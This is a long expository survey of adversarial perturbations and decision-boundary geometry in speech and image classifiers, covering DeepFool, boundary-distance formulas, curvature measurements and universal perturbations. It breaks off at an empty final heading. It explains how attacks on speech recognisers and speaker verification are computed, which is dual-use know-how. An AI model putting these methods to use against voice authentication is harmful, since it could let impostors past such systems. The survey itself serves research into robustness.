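# Adversarial perturbations and decision boundaries in speech models

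## Decision boundaries and how to measure the distance to them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that is small or hard to notice but alters the model's output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2014, and researchers have since produced them for many kinds of speech model. In the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), the computer scientist Jon Vadillo describes a spoken "yes" that people still hear as "yes" after the change, while the model outputs "no".

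A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each output. The decision boundary is where these regions meet. The farther a recording lies from that boundary, the more an attacker has to change it to get a different output. Finding that change takes less work if the attacker knows the boundary's position and shape.

Many speech models choose from a fixed list of labels. A command classifier picks one of a few words, and a speaker identification model picks one of the voices it has on file. A speaker verification system accepts or rejects a speaker's claimed identity. It turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice, and compares that with the embedding stored when the person enrolled. Detectors of synthetic speech label a recording as real or synthetic. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*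 (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on the speaker models and the detectors.

Speech recognisers, which turn audio into text, have no such list. The number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the recording, and there are decision boundaries for every short frame of audio. For these reasons, Vadillo and Santana (2019), in *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, treat transcription as a different problem from command classification. Counting successful attacks also requires a convention. *DUAP* (2026), a study of perturbations aimed at both speech recognisers and speaker identification, counts a success against a recogniser when the character error rate reaches 0.5, roughly one wrong character for every two in the original transcript. Against speaker identification, it counts a success only when the model outputs the speaker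 the attacker chose.

### From scores to a boundary

Vadillo and Santana's command classifier, for example, takes one second of sound as 16,000 samples, so each recording is a point in a space of d = 16,000 dimensions. Its twelve labels are ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus "unknown" and "silence".

For a recording x, a classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each label k and outputs the label with the highest score. If i is that label and j is another, the difference between their scores is F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x), which is positive where i scores higher than j. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, define the boundary between the two labels as the set of points where F = 0. This boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. With twelve labels, the "yes" region can have up to eleven such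 surfaces. In speaker verification, F is the similarity score minus the acceptance threshold.

The minimal perturbation r(x) is the smallest change that takes x to the boundary, and its size is the boundary distance. Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured, and two norms are common in this field. The Euclidean norm ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it increases with the energy of the added sound. The maximum norm ‖r‖∞ is the largest change to any one sample. Under the Euclidean norm, the minimal perturbation meets the boundary at right angles, because otherwise a shorter perturbation would also reach it.

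An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, so it only has to cross the nearest decision boundary. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one chosen label, which is at least as far away and often farther.

### The distance to a flat boundary

When F is linear there is an exact formula. Let F(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per sample and b is a constant. The boundary is then flat. Adding r changes F by w·r, so r reaches the boundary when w·r = −F(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂ times ‖r‖₂. No perturbation can therefore reach the boundary with a Euclidean size below

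|F(x)| / ‖w‖₂,

and r = −F(x)w / ‖w‖₂² has exactly this size. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states the result as a lemma. For the maximum norm, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₁ times ‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance becomes

|F(x)| / ‖w‖₁,

and the perturbation that attains it changes every sample by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, takes this step at double length, so that the score ends at −F(x) and the point lies well past the boundary.

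With several labels, the calculation is repeated for each label other than the predicted one, and the smallest result is the distance to the nearest boundary. The label with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest score. For example, a label whose score trails by 0.4 with a weight difference of length 1 has a boundary 0.4 away, while one that trails by 0.6 with a weight difference of length 3 has a boundary only 0.2 away.

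The second formula implies that, in high-dimensional inputs, many changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if each of d inputs may change by ε and the average absolute weight is m, the score can change by εmd. The total effect grows with d even though the limit on each input stays the same. They considered this near-linear behaviour the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks.

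A neural network's boundary is curved, so the formulas hold only close to the point where they are computed. Gradient attacks handle this by repeating the linear step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built one such attack, DeepFool, for images. It computes F and its gradient at the current point, treats the gradient as w, and moves to the flat boundary that these imply. It repeats these steps from the new point until the label changes. The procedure tends to stop on the boundary itself, so DeepFool finishes by stretching the whole perturbation by 2% to move the example past it. The distance an adversarial example lies beyond the boundary is called its overshoot. Vadillo and Santana ran DeepFool on waveforms with an overshoot setting of 10%, and it changed the label of 99.9% of the recordings they tried.

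Other gradient attacks differ mainly in how they handle the size of the perturbation. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), a study of a model that rates speech quality, sorts them into two families. The first maximises the model's error within a fixed size limit. The second adds the perturbation's size to the quantity being minimised, which searches for the boundary distance more directly. Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to estimate the direction of the perturbation or use one computed on another model.

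### One second of sound, worked through

Suppose a linear classifier takes one second of audio at 16 kHz, with samples scaled from −1 to 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and F = 0.4 for some recording. The absolute weights sum to 160, so the smallest change per sample that reaches the boundary is 0.4/160 = 0.0025 of full scale, or 20 log₁₀(0.0025) ≈ −52 dB. The Euclidean length of the weight vector w is 0.01 × √16,000 ≈ 1.26, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.4/1.26 ≈ 0.32. Because all the weights have the same magnitude, the same perturbation is the smallest under both measures.

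Random noise that moves every sample up or down by an amount a, with the signs chosen by coin toss, affects F much less than the best perturbation of the same amplitude. Some changes push with the weights and others against them, so most of the effect cancels. A sum of 16,000 random signs has a typical size of √16,000, or about 126, compared with 16,000 for aligned signs. The noise therefore typically moves F by 0.01 × 126 × a, and a has to be about 0.32 to move it by 0.4. That is −10 dB, or 126 times the amplitude of the best perturbation. Even then, only about one draw in six changes the answer, partly because half of all draws push F the wrong way.

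The gap of 42 dB explains how a model can cope with noise nearly as loud as the speech and still fail on a change hundreds of times weaker than full scale. It also means that testing with random noise reveals very little about the distance to the boundary. The gap measures how much an attacker gains by knowing the direction. An attacker who guesses directions at random has to add noise that any listener would notice, so most of the effort in a practical attack goes into finding the direction, through gradients, another model or a long series of queries.

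*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness to adversarial perturbations as the Euclidean distance to the boundary, averaged over all inputs. To define robustness to random noise, it takes the largest radius at which noise drawn uniformly from a sphere of that radius changes an input's label with probability at most ε, and averages that radius over all inputs. For linear classifiers and any fixed ε below 1/12, the paper proves that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. With ε = 1%, its bounds place this factor between 39 and 87 for the invented classifier, and direct calculation gives 54.

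Fawzi and his co-authors also show that equally accurate classifiers can have boundaries at very different distances from the data. In a toy task, images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the two classes differ very slightly in overall brightness. A linear classifier that uses brightness makes no mistakes, but for four-pixel images its boundary can lie only 0.1 from every image. A quadratic classifier that uses the line's orientation also makes no mistakes, and its boundary is 0.71 away. Fawzi and his co-authors therefore attribute adversarial examples to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. This explanation differs from Goodfellow's, though less than it seems to, since the inflexible classifier here is the linear one. The toy task still shows that high dimension alone does not determine how close the boundary is.

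An attacker who can freely mix 160 fixed patterns of random noise has more control than one limited to a single random direction, but less than one who can choose any direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary within a random subspace of m dimensions is about √(d/m) times the boundary distance, where d is the number of input dimensions. This also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For an input with 16,000 dimensions, the 160 patterns span 1% of the dimensions, so the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the boundary distance.

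| Perturbation of the invented classifier | Typical change per sample | Level relative to full scale | Multiple of boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best direction | 0.0025 | −52 dB | 1 |
| Best mixture of 160 random patterns | 0.025 | −32 dB | 10 |
| Random noise that changes 1 answer in 100 | 0.14 | −17 dB | 54 |
| Random noise that changes 1 answer in 6 | 0.32 | −10 dB | 126 |

The measured multiples averaged within 10% of the prediction on four image networks, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. The evidence for speech is less exact but consistent with this. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares a crafted perturbation with uniform random noise of the same maximum amplitude. At a maximum of 100 units on the waveform's integer scale, the crafted perturbation succeeded on 65% of recordings and the noise on far fewer. Random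 noise cancels in the same way during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on images with random noise added, and adversarial examples still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 89% for a network trained without the noise.

Everyday noise does not point in a uniformly random direction. The babble of other voices occupies the same frequencies as speech, so the √d figure probably overstates how harmless babble is. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by scaling Gaussian noise, babble, a competing talker and gradient-based perturbations to the same signal-to-noise ratios, from 0 to 40 dB, so that only the direction differs.

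### Where an attacker can make the change

So far, the perturbation has been a list of numbers added to a digital waveform. The sounds this produces are only part of the acoustic space, the set of sounds an attacker can produce.

Most speech models first convert raw samples into spectral features, which record how much energy each frequency band holds in each short stretch of time. An attacker can search for a perturbation among these features, where there are fewer numbers to change, but then has to find a waveform that produces them, and an exact match may not exist. Vocal parameters, such as pitch and speaking rate, give the attacker even fewer numbers to change. A small shift in pitch alters nearly every sample of the waveform, so it can move the waveform a very large Euclidean distance and still sound like normal speech.

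Attackers have the least control when the sound travels through a room. The loudspeaker and walls filter the perturbation, echoes overlap it, and the microphone adds noise. An adversarial example that only just crosses the boundary when given to the model as a file may fall on the original side after being played and recorded. Kamel and colleagues conclude in their survey that perturbations work well when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail over the air.

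The distance to a decision boundary has different units depending on the space in which it is measured. Ranking a pitch shift of half a semitone against a change of 0.0025 in sample value requires a common measure. The obvious choice is how different the result sounds, but that is the hardest to compute.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A successful attack finds one perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, so the distance to the boundary is at most the size of that perturbation and may be much smaller. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains that the minimal perturbation for a neural network has no closed formula, so an attack has to search step by step, and each search returns an upper bound. DeepFool takes the locally best step each time, but the sum of those steps is not guaranteed to be the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary.

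An attack can greatly overestimate the distance to a decision boundary. On GoogLeNet, an image network, DeepFool found perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, while the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step using only the signs of the gradient, needed 4.7%. These two estimates of the distance to the same boundary differ by a factor of 25. Part of the difference arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast method one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured its perturbations by Euclidean length, although it is designed for the maximum norm. Even so, anyone using only the weaker attack would have judged the network far more robust than it is.

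A failed attack does not establish a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, since a better search might have succeeded. Proving a lower bound requires showing that no perturbation below some size changes the model's output. For a linear classifier, this follows directly from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a deep network, such proofs are harder to get, and the bound is usually well below the size of the smallest successful perturbation that attacks find.

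### Loudness and what listeners hear

Papers on audio attacks usually report relative distortion, which is the peak level of the perturbation minus the peak level of the recording, in decibels. A more negative value means the perturbation is quieter relative to the recording. By convention, anything below −32 dB is acceptable. A 32 dB gap is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The invented perturbation above, at −52 dB relative to full scale, has a relative distortion of −52 dB on a recording that peaks at full scale and −32 dB on one that peaks at a tenth of full scale.

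Peak level is an unreliable measure because a single click can raise the peak of a quiet recording by 20 dB and make the same perturbation score 20 dB better. It also doesn't account for when the perturbation occurs, though noise that speech would cover is easy to hear in the pause before a word. Vadillo and Santana proposed using mean levels as well, and measuring the stretch that holds 95% of the recording's energy separately from the background on either side. Their online demonstration, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, includes recordings with an easily heard perturbation that score −40 dB by the usual measure and −19 dB by theirs.

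In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested perturbations on 18 listeners. The average relative distortion was below −40 dB for every label except "silence". The words stayed intelligible, and listeners named about 94% of all clips correctly. In a second task, listeners heard a clean clip and a perturbed one, then said which of the two matched a third clip. They were right 97% of the time for quiet recordings, 92% for medium ones and 56% for loud ones, which is close to guessing. With only 36 trials at each loudness, the 56% figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 72%. These perturbations were also designed to work on many recordings at once, which takes more distortion. Perturbations made for a single recording had already seemed inaudible to the researchers. The published version of the study had 36 listeners and reached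 the same conclusion on the usual measures.

Measures based on hearing do somewhat better. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in frequency and time, and a psychoacoustic model can estimate the level below which an added sound is inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested perturbations that were shaped to this threshold and made robust to distortion. Masking helped, but at that strength listeners still reported noise in 83% of them, compared with 100% of robust perturbations without the shaping and 6% of clean recordings. *Dompteur* (2021), which modifies a speech recogniser so that perturbations have to become audible, uses a signal-to-noise ratio computed over short segments to approximate perceived quality, and checks the result with listening tests.

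Numerical distance can also be large between sounds that people can't tell apart. A steady 500 Hz tone sounds the same when delayed by one millisecond, but its peaks now fall where its troughs were, so the difference between the two waveforms is 6 dB louder than the tone itself. Images have the same problem. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds that the direction of a perturbation matters as much as its length for what people see, and calls perceptual distance an open area of research. The direct measurements of boundary shape, nearly all of them on image classifiers, therefore use Euclidean length.

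## Boundary shape measured directly in image classifiers

Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Researchers have often drawn decision boundaries in such spaces by projecting them onto a plane, but projection distorts distances and can put distant points in the same spot. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Dylan Paiton, David Schultheiss and colleagues avoid this by searching for the boundary in the full space, along many directions from each image.

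The measurements cover two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Each has two versions, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. These examples had perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The measurements start from 100 test images, ten per class, all of which the networks classify correctly.

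### The search for nearby directions

For an image x with correct label i, the search looks for a series of perturbations δ₁, δ₂, and so on. To find the m-th, it minimises

1/L(x + δ_m) + κ‖δ_m‖₂.

L is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The first term favours perturbations that cause a mistake, while the second keeps the perturbation short. A binary search sets κ, the balance between the two terms. Some other label must score higher than i, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and δ_m must be at right angles to all the perturbations already found. Paiton and colleagues stopped after 50 perturbations per image.

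On a single flat boundary, the search would fail after one step, because any direction perpendicular to the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. If 50 perpendicular directions all reach a boundary nearby, the boundary curves around the image, boundaries with several other labels lie close by, or the first perturbation the search found was not the shortest.

The 50 perturbations are the axes of a subspace centred on the image. To locate the decision boundary between these axes, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace and used a binary search to find a point where each direction crosses the boundary. They repeated this for subspaces with fewer axes, which shows how the distance to the boundary changes as dimensions are added.

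### How the distance grows

For the first ten axes, Paiton and colleagues list each network's accuracy at several perturbation lengths. Their percentages start from the accuracy on the full test set, so dividing by that figure gives the number of the 100 images whose label changed:

| Length of perturbation | Ordinary training, axis 1 | Ordinary training, axis 10 | Adversarial training, axis 1 | Adversarial training, axis 10 |
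|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, the median distance to the boundary along the first axis is a little over 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. The distance along the tenth axis is at most about two and a half times as large. The distance grows even more slowly along later axes, and the perturbations become noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth. With adversarial training, the boundary is roughly five to ten times farther away along the first axis, and the perturbations become visible at around the twentieth.

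In most of the cross-sections that Paiton and colleagues drew, the distance from the image to the boundary also grows smoothly from one axis to the next, but in a minority the boundary is much farther away between the axes. Adversarially trained networks show less of this variation.

Changing the network's design affects the distances less than changing its training. The two networks with ordinary training have almost the same distances. Of the two with adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 has the larger distances, but the gap is small compared with the effect of adversarial training, and the two networks' training settings also differed. This comparison covers only two designs from the same family, so it is weak evidence about other designs, such as transformers.

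As with DeepFool, the search is greedy and the distances are upper bounds. They still support the claim that the boundary is close, because a better search could only find shorter distances. Comparisons between networks are less reliable, since the search may work better on one network than on another.

Paiton and colleagues left out random directions along which the boundary lies at a point where some pixel would be below 0 or above 1. At worst, this removed 60% of directions for the network with ordinary training and 40% for the one with adversarial training. Long perturbations are more likely than short ones to exceed these pixel limits, so the averages over the remaining directions are probably too low.

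The effect is worst on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly pure black or white. The boundary there was out of range 90% of the time in subspaces of only six dimensions, and the search found fewer than 30 axes for more than 95% of the digits. Five training runs with different random seeds agreed closely. A perturbation length that takes 98% of digits across the boundary along the first axis takes only about 5% across along the tenth, compared with 98% and 89% on CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues call the results on the two datasets largely consistent, but a large subspace in which the boundary stays close is much better established for CIFAR-10's small photographs than for digits.

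### Measuring how the boundary bends

The shape operator at a point on a surface describes how the direction perpendicular to the surface turns as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, one for each dimension of the surface, and their average is the mean curvature. The principal curvatures are all 1/r on a sphere of radius r and all zero on a flat surface.

A deep network provides no simple equation for the boundary F = 0, where F is again the difference between two labels' scores. Paiton and colleagues get round this with the implicit function theorem. Close to a known boundary point, they treat one input value as a function g of all the others, so that the boundary becomes the graph of g. The slopes ∇g and the matrix of second derivatives H_g follow from the derivatives of F, and the shape operator is

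s = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²).

At the top of a circle of radius r, the slope is zero and the second derivative is −1/r, so s = 1/r, which is the correct curvature. Projecting the operator onto a subspace, as P s Pᵀ, gives the curvature inside that subspace. Because the method needs second derivatives, the networks were trained with smooth activation functions, which hardly changed the accuracy.

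The curvature measurements cover 50 images with ten directions each on ResNet-50, and ten images on WideResNet-70-16. At every point measured, the boundary bends one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It bends more between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images, and more within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training flattens the boundary in both places, most clearly in the subspaces found by the search.

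In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues computed principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two older networks, LeNet and NiN. They found that the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The curvature was skewed towards negative values, and Paiton and colleagues found the same skew with ordinary training. The sign reverses when curvature is measured from the other side of the boundary, so the average curvature near an adversarial example is positive. Fawzi and colleagues used this change of sign to detect adversarial examples whose perturbations were very small.

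They also found that different images share the strongly curved directions. From 100 training images, they built a subspace of 200 shared directions, which is 6.5% of the dimensions. For LeNet, projecting an adversarial perturbation onto this subspace kept 64% of its length, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to the subspace also caused far more errors than noise outside it. These shared directions are one reason to expect universal perturbations, each of which changes the output for many inputs.

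Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, and they tested two of them on spheres. The formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis missed the true curvature by as much as 150,000. It removes the component perpendicular to the boundary without first scaling the gradient to length one. Fawzi and colleagues give the same formula, so their principal curvatures are sound only if their code scaled the gradient.

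The case against the other formula, which Ben Poole and colleagues used in 2016, is much weaker. In all nine tests, its average error on a sphere of radius r in n dimensions is exactly 1/(nr). That is the error one would get from n − 1 correct curvatures and one extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface, and dropping the zero corrects the result.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimated boundary curvature without access to the network's gradients, by fitting circles to boundary points in a plane through the image. At comparable distances on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the logarithm of the curvature was 3.24 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.17 for the most robust of three adversarially trained versions. Standard CIFAR-10 networks also had more curved boundaries than robust ones. Robustness and flatness were less closely related among the robust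 networks. Of four trained against maximum-norm perturbations, the least robust had a flatter boundary near the image than the next two in order of robustness.

Sun also found that the boundaries crossed by targeted attacks were more curved than those crossed by untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 the logarithms nearest the image were −1.66 for targeted attacks and −2.38 for untargeted ones, and on ImageNet they were 2.23 and −0.67. The estimates depend on a rough guess at the boundary's perpendicular direction, which is typically off by about 40 degrees, and they fell somewhat when Sun used more queries to make that guess. The difference between standard and robust networks is too large for this to explain, but the individual values are approximate.

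It would take less computation to find where the network's output is most sensitive to small changes and assume that the boundary is there. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) proves that this works for an ideal two-class classifier under certain Gaussian assumptions, if one measures the sensitivity of the output probabilities. It can fail for the raw scores and for a network's internal layers, where sensitivity may even be lowest at the boundary. For example, a linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient doesn't show where the boundary is.

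### Pockets, protrusions and large regions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suggested that these examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Their experiments supported this. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly under random noise that made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly under adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong. They also compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which have zero probability but lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line.

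Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange decision rule. They proposed instead that the boundary is tilted and lies close to the images as a result.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) noted in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that gradient searches from a natural image reach the boundary in very few steps, but random noise seldom does. They concluded that few directions lead to the boundary within a short distance. Their detector flags an image that lacks at least one of these properties. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, it caught 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet while wrongly flagging 20% of natural ones.

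Paiton and colleagues interpret Szegedy's pockets of adversarial examples as isolated, and Yu's account as describing sharp protrusions in the boundary. They say that their measurements refute both, and favour a third view, held by Goodfellow among others, that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions. Their results do count against tiny, isolated pockets and thin protrusions, because the boundary stays close to the input across whole subspaces and changes smoothly between the axes.

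The results are consistent with what Szegedy and Yu observed about random noise. The subspace has 50 of the full space's 3,072 dimensions, or 1.6%, so a random direction in the full space has, on average, about an eighth of its length inside the subspace. Noise would therefore have to be about eight times as long to move an input as far within the subspace as a perturbation confined to it. The boundary can be near in almost every direction of a well-chosen subspace even though random sampling of the full space almost never finds it. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "dense", which can describe either the chosen subspace or the full space.

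Distance to the boundary also doesn't measure how far the misclassified region extends beyond it. The search would return the same distances if the image were surrounded by only a thin layer of errors. In practice, a perturbation slightly larger than needed could then pass through the layer, and the image would be classified correctly again.

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives the same label form a connected region. They took two images with the same predicted label and checked the straight line between them. Where the midpoint had another label, they moved it back into the region by the shortest route and repeated the procedure on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of natural images, 1,000 pairs of a natural image and an adversarial example, and 1,000 pairs in which the adversarial example had started as random noise. They found a path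 within the region every time, and it was usually nearly straight. An adversarial example classified as a puma therefore belongs to the same connected region as photographs of pumas. But the regions aren't convex, since a random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended this from paths to loops. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which every sampled point kept the label. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, including transformers. In a control region with a known hole, the procedure correctly failed on loops around the hole once the hole was big enough to detect. Loops in trained CIFAR-100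 networks were much easier to fill than loops in untrained ones, where 643 of 1,520 remained unresolved. These results suggest that the regions have no large tunnels through them. They provide little evidence about small pockets, because in three or more dimensions a surface can pass around one.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the strongest claim that the region of images a network assigns to a class is large. They started from images of pure noise and changed each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while natural photographs of one class varied along only about 10. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to almost every image. Across 18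 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, and their regions lay farther from random noise. The most robust network's regions still had about 250 dimensions.

The measurements of distance and dimension are not independent. If a region is close to the starting noise, each image needs only a small change to reach it and keeps nearly all of the noise's variation, so a short distance by itself produces a high estimate of dimension. Salvatore and colleagues show that standard networks classify a huge variety of noise with high confidence, which fits large regions much better than small pockets. It is less certain whether the high dimension causes the short distances.

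### Why some directions are short

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the directions in which the boundary is close back to the training data. They began with an artificial task in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The trained network classified every test point correctly. Its median boundary distance was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when they confined the search to the other 99. The median was 27.9 in a random three-dimensional subspace and 102 in one perpendicular to the useful direction.

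The experiments on real images measured the distance to the decision boundary along different spatial frequencies, by restricting DeepFool to one frequency band at a time. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low frequencies and distant in high ones, while on CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. The differences disappeared when the distances were measured along random directions, so whether the pattern is visible depends on the choice of directions.

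The design of the networks might have caused this pattern, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances to the boundary moved with the information to its new frequencies, though the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images without their high frequencies. Its boundary was much farther from the data in those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images was only about three percentage points lower. A network trained on the original images had only 27% accuracy on the filtered ones. These experiments are good evidence that a network places its boundary close to the data in directions that helped it tell the training classes apart.

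Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used perturbations that were mostly in low frequencies, but the distance to the decision boundary unexpectedly grew most in high frequencies. Small shifts in the training data had evidently led the network to stop using fine detail. Moving just 100 training images across the old boundary and continuing training pushed the boundary much farther from those images but changed it far less around others.

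### What speech measurements would need

The frequency experiment is the easiest to transfer to speech, because sound divides naturally into frequency bands. One could measure the smallest perturbation within each band that crosses the boundary, then remove or swap bands in the training recordings, retrain and measure again. If the image result holds, a command classifier trained on recordings with nothing above 4 kHz should have no nearby boundary in the directions above 4 kHz, even if it accepts audio containing those frequencies. Speech also varies over time, so the same test could compare vowels, consonants and pauses.

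Searching for perpendicular directions may be easier in waveforms than in images. Most audio samples lie well inside their permitted range, unlike the black and white pixels of MNIST, so fewer directions should be ruled out for pushing values past the limits. Measuring curvature takes more computation, because the matrix of second derivatives for a one-second command with 16,000 samples has 256 million entries, about 27 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 image. The conversion to spectral features also has to be smooth enough to differentiate twice.

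For speech recognisers, researchers must also choose which boundary to measure. A search for any change in the transcript might find 50 directions that each alter one letter, while the boundary for a chosen sentence lies much farther away. Sun's results suggest that this more distant boundary could also be more curved, but they may not carry over to speech, because a targeted image attack aims for one of a fixed set of labels, while a targeted attack on a recogniser must produce a whole sequence.

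To test whether training also affects the boundary more than design does in audio models, researchers would need to train several designs, each both ordinarily and adversarially, and run the same search on all of them. Measuring the perturbations by Euclidean length would make the results comparable with those for images. Researchers would also need to measure each perturbation in a way based on hearing, to show whether the directions in which the boundary is close matter to a listener.

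## One perturbation that works on many recordings of spoken commands

A perturbation made for one recording depends only on the shape of the decision boundary near that recording. A universal perturbation is a single sound that changes the output for many recordings. It can be quiet only if the boundaries near those recordings have something in common, so it provides indirect evidence about boundary shape in speech models, where few direct measurements exist.

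Let r(x) again be the minimal perturbation for a recording x. If the boundary near x is flat, adding v crosses it when

v·r(x) ≥ ‖r(x)‖₂²,

which means that v extends at least as far in the direction of r(x) as r(x) itself does. Suppose 100 recordings each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary. If their minimal perturbations all point the same way, a v of length 1 crosses all 100 boundaries. If the minimal perturbations are at right angles to one another, the shortest v that crosses every boundary is their sum, which has length 10. For 10,000 such recordings it would have length 100.

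### Flat and curved boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved that short universal perturbations exist under either of two models of the decision boundary. Both models assume that every input is at distance 1 from the boundary.

In the flat model, the minimal perturbations of almost all inputs lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Some v with a length of √(em)/δ times the boundary distance, where e ≈ 2.718, then changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs if one may either add or subtract it for each input. The choice of sign matters because, in a linear classifier with two labels, a v that carries one class across the boundary pushes the other class farther from it. For a linear classifier with twelve labels, m is 11, so a v about eleven times the boundary distance is enough for half of the inputs. In deep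 networks m is usually larger than the number of labels, and the bound is too loose to explain universal perturbations as small as those attacks find.

The curved model doesn't require the minimal perturbations to point in similar directions. Picture an input 1 unit inside a circular boundary of radius 5. A step straight outwards reaches the boundary after 1 unit. A step at right angles to that one reaches it after 3 units, although it would never reach a flat boundary, and it works equally well to the left or to the right. If the boundary bends around many inputs along the same sideways directions, one v can cross it for all of them. When the curvature is at least κ along most directions in a shared subspace of m dimensions, a v no longer than

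√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of roughly a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. Stronger curvature makes this v shorter. The model also predicts that random vectors from the shared subspace will work, with no further search.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors tested this prediction on LeNet, one of the older CIFAR-10 networks described above. They used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundary bends most strongly around the image. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length needed with ordinary random noise. Random vectors from the subspace of minimal perturbations, which should work according to the flat model, did worse. Paiton and colleagues' doubts about the curvature formula apply here too, but the 85% is a direct count of changed labels and doesn't depend on the exact curvature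 values. So the evidence favors the curved model for this image network.

### A universal perturbation for spoken commands

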